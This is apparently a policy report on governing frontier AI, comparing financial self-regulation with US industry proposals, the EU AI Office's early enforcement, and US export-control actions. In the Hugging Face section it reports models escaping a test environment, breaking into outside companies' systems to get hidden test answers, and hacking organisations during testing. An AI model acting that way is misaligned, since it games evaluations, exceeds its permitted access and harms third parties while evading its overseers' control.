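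The conflict became much more harmful when banks began packaging mortgages into securities. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and pay only for the rating it used. The official US inquiry into the 2008 crisis found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Bad models and an unexpected fall in house prices explain some of these downgrades, so the conflict can't explain all of them.

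Regulators made the problem worse by writing credit ratings into their rules. Banks could hold less capital against highly rated securities, so issuers needed a high rating whether or not it was accurate. An AI law could create the same demand for lenient certificates if it required developers to be certified but nobody checked the certifiers' work.

In 2010, after the financial crisis, the US Senate voted for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to complex securities, similar to the auditor assignment that worked in Gujarat. The final law required the SEC to study the idea first. The SEC did the study but never adopted the idea, and most issuers still choose and pay their own rating agency.

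### How accounting rules became independent

Accounting is a more encouraging precedent. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) describes how the profession's bodies founded an international standards committee in 1973. The committee remained a club until the SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001, its successor's board members became full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and took salaries from a foundation they didn't control. Securities regulators gained a say over appointments in 2009, but not over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards.

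The United States has its own board with a similar design. It used to depend partly on voluntary contributions, but in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress funded it through a compulsory fee on listed companies. The money still comes from industry, but no company can threaten to stop paying. Whether companies can withhold the money seems a better test of independence than whether it comes from industry.

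But an independent standard-setter wasn't enough to make audits reliable. Enron had to follow the standard-setter's rules, but it also paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Congress therefore created a second body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to inspect the auditors. The Oversight Board reported that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinion in 39 percent of the audits it inspected in 2024, down from 46 percent in 2023. It picks risky audits to inspect, so the overall rate is probably lower, and a badly supported opinion can still be correct. Even so, professional auditors who face regular inspections still aren't consistently careful.

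Politicians can also pressure an independent board. In 1994, the US accounting board planned to make companies count employee stock options as an expense. Companies lobbied against the plan, the Senate voted 88 to 9 to urge the board to drop it, and the board shelved it for a decade.

### Five plans in eleven weeks

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led Frontier AI Standards Body on 14 July 2026. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. A board of independent technical experts would review the models under federal oversight. Participation would be voluntary at first and become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work. Hassabis wrote that the body's funding should "likely mostly come from industry" so that it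 could attract talent and pay for large-scale testing, according to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026).

Like the brokers' self-regulation, the proposed process would start voluntary and become compulsory, but the proposal leaves open who decides when the process has proved itself. If the developers decide, they can keep it voluntary indefinitely by maintaining that it hasn't. A law could prevent this by setting the date in advance and requiring an act of Congress to delay it.

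Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The new body would report to the SEC. Developers wanted more predictable treatment after the government's export controls in June, and Wall Street firms wanted protection from AI-enabled cyberattacks. Both industries would help set the standards. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's reporting, notes that the funding, the type of testing and the SEC's exact role were unclear. By September, Gadinis was describing a version in which the body would report to a Treasury official instead.

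The administration then circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for developers of the most advanced models. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* that the order had stalled by August because too few people inside the administration supported it. An executive order would have struggled to copy FINRA's main power anyway, because a president can tell federal agencies what to buy, but a general ban on releases by non-members would probably need an act of Congress.

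With the government plan stalled, the developers went ahead on their own. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were discussing a standards body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for joint testing and auditing in September. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they planned to launch the body without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. It is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that it would set standards for pre-release testing and incident reporting and certify outside auditors, but that its enforcement powers were still undefined.

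On 29 September, six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. President Trump published it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain that "super intelligence" here is simply Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies committed to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists:

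- controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no legal duties but leaves room for later laws. Trump called it "morally binding". The White House announced no way of enforcing it, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The vice president had praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

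The table compares FINRA with the plans as their backers or news reports described them. "Undefined" means no public account specified the point. The table omits the draft order because only its basic purpose became public.

| | Funding | Membership | Model access | Sanctions | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Compulsory fees | Required by law | Not applicable; can demand members' records | Fines, suspension, expulsion | SEC |
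| Hassabis | Mostly industry | Voluntary, then required for US release | Up to 30 days before release | Loss of US market once compulsory; others undefined | Federal government; agency undefined |
| Treasury-backed plan | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined | SEC, later reportedly a Treasury official |
| Standards Authority | Undefined | Three founders; rules for others undefined | Undefined | Undefined | None |
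| Joint Commitment | Undefined | Six signatories | Outside auditor; terms undefined | None | None |

The plans weakened as they came closer to being carried out. Hassabis's version would eventually have shut a developer out of the US market, whereas the one that companies signed has no penalty. The administration, not the developers, abandoned the federal version, so this doesn't show that the developers were insincere in July. But they could have used contracts to give their own authority some enforcement power. Each could deposit money that it would lose if an independent panel found a breach, or agree that its cloud supplier would delay a model that hadn't passed.

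The accord's plan for an outside auditor could improve on current practice sooner than its other parts. Some developers already let outsiders test their models, and a common commitment could extend this to all six. But the accord doesn't specify who chooses the auditor, who pays, what the auditor can see, or whether anyone else reads the report. If each company makes those choices for itself, the audits will resemble the old ones in Gujarat, except that Gujarat had a regulator that could cut off the electricity.

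### Could industry pay for honest tests?

Nguyen and colleagues think a FINRA-style body is a reasonable idea, but that five questions remain open: its independence, its handling of national security, its legitimacy, its access to models and talent, and the quality of its measurements. On independence, they doubt that a board with more public than industry members, like FINRA's, is enough. Public members can also have conflicts of interest, and the board's priorities may shift as these change.

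Under the proposal, industry money could pay for testing equipment but not for defining "safe". RAND, a research institute with experience of classified work, could do the testing with the Center for Democracy & Technology, which specialises in civil rights. This separation would stop a developer from influencing both the test and its result. It would also create more places where work could stall, and the proposal doesn't say who would pay for the definitions instead.

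Hassabis's practical case for industry funding is still good, and a compulsory fee like the US accounting board's would address most of the concern about conflicts of interest. The voluntary Standards Authority can't impose such a fee, because its founders can stop paying.

Nguyen and colleagues also want any agreement to tie funding to model access for several years, so that a company can't quietly withdraw either one. The access would include models that a developer uses only internally. Companies now usually grant access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements, which gives an evaluator a reason to avoid offending the company it depends on for access. A multi-year contract would weaken that incentive until the contract came up for renewal.

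The proposed certificates would cover a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, not a single test score, and early results would be labeled provisional. That suits models that change often. But customers could easily take a certificate of good procedures to mean that the model is safe, as investors took top credit ratings to mean that an investment was safe. The certificate should therefore state what the evaluators tested and what they couldn't test.

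### Secrets, rivals and allies

An AI testing body might discover a new way to attack computer networks, while FINRA's examinations don't usually uncover anything that sensitive to national security. Nguyen and colleagues also expect that the body's access to every developer's unreleased models would make it a major target for spies. They propose public ratings, confidential findings for the developer and classified details for the government. A small group with security clearances would pass on information about threats, but the government wouldn't write the tests. The public could see the ratings without learning how to misuse the models, but outside researchers couldn't check them, so somebody with clearance and no ties to the developers would have to review a sample of the ratings.

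Smaller developers worry instead about being shut out. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, which echoes Stigler's complaint that industries use rules to keep out competitors. Gomez has an obvious interest in saying so, but if three companies set the tests for everyone else, they would also have an interest in making those tests hard for newcomers. Giving seats to smaller developers and customers would help, as would applying the rules only to models above a stated level of capability.

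Antitrust law also makes it risky for a private group to act against outsiders. In 1959, the New York Stock Exchange ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to a Texas broker, Harold Silver, without giving a reason. The Supreme Court ruled in 1963 that Silver could sue under antitrust law, partly because no government agency had the power to review the exchange's decision. AI developers that agreed among themselves to delay releases or shut out a competitor could face a similar lawsuit. Federal oversight would protect the developers as well as the public, if the law clearly authorised their actions.

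Nguyen and colleagues expect allies such as the EU, the UK, South Korea and Japan to be reluctant to accept an American, industry-funded body as the judge of international standards. Their proposal would reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups, and protect funding for testing AI's effects on privacy and other rights. Giving allies seats could also reduce duplicate testing, but only if they could see the evidence, which would be difficult when findings are classified.

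### Self-regulation, an agency or independent boards

Graham Steele, a former US Treasury official, states the main objection in the title of his September 2026 paper for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*. The financial record supports that conclusion. FINRA works alongside securities laws, SEC investigators, courts and customers who can bring claims, and has never had to control the whole industry alone. Self-regulation of brokers also did little about the banks, mortgage lenders and rating agencies behind the 2008 crisis, because most of their activities were outside FINRA's reach.

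Senator Bernie Sanders similarly wants binding international rules instead of voluntary standards. The developers can reply that binding rules can't currently be passed in Washington and that a voluntary body could start testing sooner. That is a good reason to start one, but not to let it replace legislation. A voluntary body could help Congress by showing which tests work and what they cost, but Congress may also treat its existence as a reason to do nothing.

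The developers disagree with the White House about how much the accord achieved. Amodei called it only "a start", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta used the same phrase. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Even supporters of light regulation have reservations. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step", but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Londoño had been more critical of the government's own voluntary testing framework, predicting in a Cato statement, *Cato's Londoño*, that a framework the public couldn't read wouldn't reassure anyone. The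 same criticism would apply to a Standards Authority that kept its rules or results private.

Gadinis rejects both self-regulation and a new federal agency. An agency would answer to a president who can dismiss its leaders, and under self-regulation nobody independent checks that a company follows its own procedures. Developers already have many of these procedures. Microsoft, for example, has reviewed more than 1,900 cases of sensitive AI use since 2019, and one review led it to refuse to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. Gadinis therefore proposes an independent board to write the standards and a corps of auditors to check each developer against them.

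This approach is more convincing as a way to write good standards than as a way to enforce them. Microsoft's refusal shows that an internal review can stop a product, but one example isn't enough to tell how often such reviews stop the right ones. Gadinis also cites OpenAI's nonprofit board, which failed as a check on the company's chief executive. That failure suggests that internal controls are weakest when they threaten the people in charge. The Joint Commitment has the same weakness because its final layer is a board committee.

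Accounting boards also depend on governments more than Gadinis's argument suggests. Companies follow accounting standards because securities law requires them to, and the international board became independent because the SEC withheld its recognition. An AI standards board would need a similar law, and someone to punish developers that ignored its standards. A president could still weaken enforcement, but would find it harder to rewrite the standards quietly. Courts, state governments and foreign regulators could enforce the same standards if the federal government didn't.

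## The European Union's AI Office in its first months of enforcement

The American plans for an AI regulator remain mostly proposals, but the European Union has had one with full legal powers since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can investigate the companies that develop general-purpose models, demand access to the models and prepare fines. It is the first enforcement body created specifically for AI that oversees frontier developers, so its record is the first evidence of how such a body uses its powers. By early December it had asked developers many questions but had not announced a fine or completed a case.

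### A regulator inside the European Commission

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and has no separate legal existence. The AI Act defines it as one of the Commission's functions. The definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's annotated *Article 90*, makes every reference to the AI Office a reference to the Commission. Any fine on a developer will be the Commission's decision.

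Placing the AI Office inside the Commission has advantages. The Commission has spent decades bringing competition cases against large companies, and its lawyers are used to defending fines in court. EU case law also limits how much discretion lawmakers can give to a separate agency, so an independent AI regulator might have had weaker powers.

The disadvantage is that a fine could damage the Commission's other goals. The Commission negotiates trade with the United States, where most frontier developers are based. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The AI Office also promotes the industry it regulates. For example, the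 Commission has announced that the office is inviting European AI companies to offer their products to a network of innovation hubs. The United States separated the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion in 1974.

The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine the Commission imposes. This protects developers from excessive fines, but it does little if the Commission is too lenient, because the Court can't review a fine that the Commission decided not to impose.

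### A year of duties without enforcement

Developers' duties under the Act began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Under the timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the Act as a whole applies from August 2026, but some chapters apply a year earlier. These include the chapter on general-purpose models and the chapter on penalties, except for Article 101, which contains the fines for developers of those models. The Commission's investigative powers are in a chapter that applies only from August 2026. *Enforcement of the EU AI Act*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, corrects widespread reports that these powers would apply in full from 2025.

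The gap gave developers time to prepare. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, describes the AI Office's approach during that year as very cooperative (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

It also left the Commission dependent on developers' voluntary cooperation while models were becoming much better at hacking. In May 2026, Sharecast News (2026) reported that OpenAI was offering the Commission access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for finding software vulnerabilities. Talks with Anthropic about its Mythos model were at an earlier stage after four or five meetings. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, pointed out that access would become mandatory in August, according to Pisonero Hernández. Until then, a developer could refuse access without breaking any rule the Commission could enforce.

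### What the Commission can demand

The main powers are in Article 91, Article 92, Article 93 and Article 101 of the Act.

| Article | Power | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and other information needed to check compliance | Must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| 92 | Test a model, or appoint independent experts to test it; demand access, including source code | Must consult a board of member states; can check compliance this way only if the Article 91 information is insufficient |
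| 93 | Require compliance or safety measures; restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Must be "necessary and appropriate"; safety measures require a worrying evaluation first |
| 101 | Fine up to 3 percent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Breach must be intentional or negligent; developer can respond first |

The €15 million figure matters only for developers with a turnover below €500 million, since 3 percent of anything larger is more than that.

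These powers resemble Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid. Before using any of the first three, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If, during a dialogue under Article 93, the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can fine a developer for refusing a request for information or giving a misleading answer, even if the developer has broken no other rule. The maximum fine is the same as for breaking a safety duty, so a developer that hides damaging records risks a fine as large as the one it is trying to avoid. Hiding them might still benefit the developer if the records would lead the Commission to take the model off the market.

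In July the Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out detailed procedures for evaluations and goes further than Article 92's brief mention of source code. The Commission can demand a model's weights, access to the computers that run it, and every kind of access that the developer's employees have. Evaluators can inspect and change the model's internal state while it is running. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging, which should stop the company from learning what the tests are and training a model to pass them. Seth and Sankarapu found that independent verifiers usually lack this depth of access. Experts whom the Commission appoints could now get it, though nobody has yet reported that any have used it.

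When choosing these experts, the Commission must consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months, but it doesn't have to reject those who have. This is probably sensible, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned by testing them for developers. But the Gujarat audits suggest that the Commission should at least have someone else recheck their work.

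### Orders, and the power to stop a release

Article 93 lets the Commission order a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and appointing a representative in the EU. Oddly, it doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the duty to test the riskiest models. The Commission can order safety measures for one of those models only after evaluating it and finding "serious and substantiated concern".

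If a developer skips a required test for dangerous cyber abilities, the Commission can fine it. But to require safeguards, the Commission has to test the model itself and find a serious danger, which is the work the developer was supposed to do. The Commission could instead restrict or withdraw the model, since the Article doesn't expressly require an evaluation for that. The developer would probably argue in court that such a drastic step is not "necessary and appropriate" without an evaluation.

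The July procedures let the Commission act faster when there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight points to a breach. It can then order interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market, before it opens a formal case. But unlike a drug company, an AI developer doesn't have to wait for approval, so the Commission has to act before the release.

The legal basis for this power is open to challenge. None of the four articles mentions interim measures, and the Commission wrote the procedures itself under its authority to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines. A developer could argue that this authority does not extend to blocking a release.

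Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The maximum fine depends on the developer's turnover in the "preceding financial year". If the Commission follows its practice in competition cases, it will use the year before its decision, so a long case would raise the maximum for a fast-growing developer.

### The first requests

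On 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. The requests went to more than 30 companies, according to the Ukrainian news report *More than 30 AI companies were covered*. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman cited in the report, described them as part of a continuing dialogue.

Each letter was titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company can decline to answer a simple request without being fined, but Article 101 of the AI Act contains no such exception. Mätzler infers from the questions that the AI Office expects developers to have worked out whether their models fall under the Act and pose systemic risk, written the required documents, appointed a representative, and either signed the EU's code of practice or found another way to meet the same requirements. Developers of models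 with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

Virkkunen gave more detail in October. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

A broad first round like this is a good way to find out which developers have no paperwork. Because it can't show whether the paperwork is accurate, the AI Office would have to compare the answers with test logs, interview employees or run its own tests to check. It has not publicly announced an evaluation under Article 92.

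The AI Office also opened three channels through which outsiders can report breaches, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026):

- The complaint tool is open to any person or organisation, but covers AI systems that the office supervises, such as a chatbot, and not the underlying models.
- The whistleblower tool is for people who work with developers of either systems or models.
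- A third channel is for "downstream" companies that build products on someone else's model and think that the model's developer has broken the rules.

The whistleblower tool may be the most valuable of these, because employees are the most likely to know that a developer skipped a test. Downstream companies know less about testing and may hesitate to accuse a supplier they depend on. They do have an additional right to comment before the Commission drops a case it opened after their complaint. This falls well short of Ayres and Braithwaite's tripartism, since the complainant can't see the Commission's evidence or bring the case itself.

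### Outside experts who can raise an alarm

The Scientific Panel gives outsiders a more formal way to put pressure on the Commission. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent experts, most of them academics, on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). They include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Miles Brundage, whose proposals for private auditing came up earlier.

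Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk in the EU or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), a copy of the panel's rules, shows that a simple majority of members must agree, which means at least 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer.

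The Commission may investigate after an alert from the panel, but Article 90 doesn't require it to act, publish the alert or explain a decision to ignore it. The FDA can also overrule its advisers, but it has to do so publicly, as it did with Aduhelm. Requiring the Commission to publish a summary of each alert and its response would make ignoring the panel just as visible.

Getting 31 experts to agree could also take too long in an emergency. On 9 October, the panel held a special meeting about models escaping their developers' control, the monitoring of models, and AI that improves AI. The Commission's page about the panel, last updated on 5 November, mentions the meeting but no alert.

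### The Hugging Face break-in

The events that led to that meeting began just before the Commission gained its powers. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Next Web reported that one was OpenAI's flagship, Sol, and that the models were trying to get the hidden answers to the test. On 31 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three other organisations during testing, according to Fortune (2026).

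JURIST reported in *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) that both companies informed EU officials. That is better than in May, when OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident. But nothing suggests that the Commission would have discovered either break-in by itself, so we can't judge from this case how well the AI Office would do against a developer that kept quiet.

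The Commission then moved up the pyramid one step at a time. The companies first handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin writes that the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests, citing the Euronews report that broke the story, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Among other things, the Commission wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any organisations based in the EU.

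On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month, or in January if the decision was delayed. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) includes a more cautious statement from a Commission spokesperson, who told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the investigations were therefore planned but not open.

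The break-ins happened in July, when the developers' duties already applied but Article 101 did not, so OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that a fine would punish them retroactively. The Commission could avoid much of this argument by asking whether the companies' precautions were still inadequate after 2 August.

### Does the Act cover a model before its release?

A more fundamental dispute is whether the Act applies to tests inside a company at all. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. Another provision exempts research, testing and development before release. On this reading, a developer could let an unreleased model break into a hospital's computers during a test without violating the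 AI Act, though that might violate other laws.

The Commission could reply that Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that stem from a model's development. It could also point out that, according to its guidance, developers must notify it when they know that they are developing one of the most advanced models. That duty would make little sense if the Act did not cover models before their release. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the break-ins could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

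The research exemption also excludes testing in "real-world conditions", but a judge might be reluctant to apply that exclusion to the models' escape, even though they reached real systems at Hugging Face. In the Act, the phrase refers to a planned trial of a system outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had meant to keep its models inside a closed environment.

Much could depend on whether the developer was testing a model it already sold in the EU. If so, the exemption for the period before release wouldn't help it. If the model was unreleased, the Commission would have to persuade a court that the duty to manage risks begins during development.

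The notification duty makes the Commission's reading plausible, but the definition is a serious obstacle, and a developer facing a fine of 3 percent of its turnover would have a strong reason to appeal. A case would be safer if the developer had later released the model. By the time of release, the developer clearly had to assess the model's risks, and an escape during testing would be important evidence about them. The Commission could ask whether the developer took the escape into account and fixed its cause before release.

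That approach would still leave out a model that the company only ever uses internally, perhaps for its own AI research. If the courts accept the narrower reading, only the EU's lawmakers could close this gap. The simplest amendment would apply the duties on security and risk assessment once a model's training compute reaches a set threshold, whether or not the developer plans to sell it.

### National authorities and postponed rules

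The AI Office shares enforcement of the rest of the Act with national authorities. It supervises AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers those that EU institutions use.

Governments had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, but many missed the deadline. When the Commission announced the start of enforcement a year later, it was still reminding governments that the system depended on authorities being properly appointed and adequately resourced.

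Lawmakers have also postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, will now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The postponement came in the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that also bans, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual images.

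None of this delays the duties of frontier developers, but it makes harm from their models harder to deal with. Suppose a small company builds a recruitment tool on a frontier model and the tool rejects qualified applicants. The national authority is responsible for the tool and the AI Office for the model, so they would have to work out together whether the tool or the model is at fault. Until December 2027, the company doesn't have to meet the high-risk rules, and in a country with no functioning authority there may be nobody to ask the AI Office for help.

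The Commission can sometimes use other laws. In January 2026, it opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, after sexualised images made with X's Grok tool appeared on the site (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Commission could do this because X is a large platform. That law would be much less useful against a developer that sells its model only to businesses.

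### Is the Commission moving too slowly?

Critics worried about the Commission's resolve before it had its powers. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained in July that Europe's response to the Hugging Face break-in had been "silence". Researchers and civil society organisations urged the Commission's leaders in a letter to use their powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years".

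Touzet wanted the AI Office, which had only about 35 people working on enforcement, to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. Cyber risks were a possible starting point, but Touzet warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because they had not yet caused a visible accident. Baldwin and Black had the same concern about regulators that react to incidents. The AI Office opened its best-known inquiry so far in response to two incidents that the developers disclosed themselves, but in August it sent requests to companies that had reported no incident.

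A Commission official answered that the AI Office wants a "constructive dialogue" with developers while it monitors the market and the concerns of national regulators and citizens. There are reasonable arguments for this approach. Developers that expect a fine for every mistake may stop volunteering information, and the Commission learned of both break-ins from the companies involved. A weak first case could also do lasting damage if the Court threw it out. But Trump's threats give developers a reason to doubt that the Commission will ever go beyond dialogue.

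Four months without a fine is weak evidence that the Commission lacks resolve. The Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest platforms in late August 2023. The Commission opened its first formal case under it, against X, that December, and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, two years later. If the Commission opened an investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic in December or January, it would be moving almost as quickly.

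The second part of that timetable is more worrying, because if an AI case also takes two years, the Commission will be deciding whether OpenAI safely contained a model that the company may have replaced several times by then. A fine could still deter other breaches, but it would come too late to make the next few models safer. Binding commitments could work much faster. OpenAI and Anthropic could agree to isolate models more strictly during tests and let outside experts check the arrangements, and the Commission could make those commitments binding without first proving a breach. If either company broke them, the Commission could reopen the case.

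## How the United States and China enforce through existing agencies

The United States and China have no equivalent of the EU's AI Office, but both have kept AI models from the public through agencies they already had. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models. Since 2023, China's internet regulator has required companies to pass a security assessment before launching a public chatbot. The American action was fast and secret. The Chinese assessment has published pass marks, but it mostly concerns what a model says rather than what it could help someone do.

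### A voluntary framework, then a compulsory order

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, requires officials to design a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose.

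The 30 days therefore come before a limited release, and the public may have to wait longer. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). The test covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a licensing requirement. Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that the administration couldn't lawfully have created one anyway unless an existing statute or a new act of Congress allowed it.

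Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used an existing power to order Anthropic, by letter, to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to make sure it complied, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports. Commerce ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the models returned the next day.

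The legal basis was doubtful. Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner can count as exporting it, even inside the United States. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog explains that these rules fit a chatbot badly because the model's future answers don't exist yet, and Commerce has said that potential access alone is not a release. Commerce could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items, but the category for model weights was part of a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had rescinded in 2025.

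### One withdrawal was enough

The directive still changed another company's behaviour within two weeks. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

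OpenAI had good reason to take the request seriously. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days. If the withdrawn models bring in over 58 percent of a developer's revenue, a withdrawal that long costs more than the EU's maximum fine, which is about 11 days of turnover. A withdrawal also takes effect immediately. In Ayres and Braithwaite's terms, the government had started at the top of the enforcement pyramid, and OpenAI could see that the government was willing to do so again.

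In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that these steps together amount to licensing. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that the president decided alone, in near-total secrecy and without explicit authority from Congress. Some on the right agree about the effect. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the order "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

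There is strong evidence that the government controlled when at least three models became available to the public. It is less clear how routine this control has become.

### Rules that only some companies have seen

The White House presented a finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others on 4 August. Forlini (2026) reported that day that the White House had no plans to publish it. The companies at the meeting agreed to the framework, but the public and much of the industry still didn't know which models it covered, where the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were, according to Fortune (2026).

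The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the framework and its legal basis, as Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, explains. In September, the two sides agreed on a narrower request. On 30 October, the government refused to release anything. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index of what it withheld, 60 pages in all:

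- the framework itself, which is seven pages long and dated 31 July
- a May draft of an executive order, which the government cites as the record of its legal authority
- 28 messages to AI companies, mostly emails, naming the partners cleared to use a covered model before release

The messages run from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch, to 17 September. This suggests officials were still approving partners months after the dispute over GPT-5.6, although the index doesn't identify the models.

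The government has a reasonable case for keeping part of the framework secret. If it published its hacking tests, developers could train models to pass them, and foreign intelligence services could learn what worries the NSA. But it could safely publish the timetable, the officials responsible, the number of models they have reviewed and the grounds on which they can ask for a delay. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. The public may also be getting less information about test results than before. A letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) cites reports that the administration told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, to stop publishing its findings.

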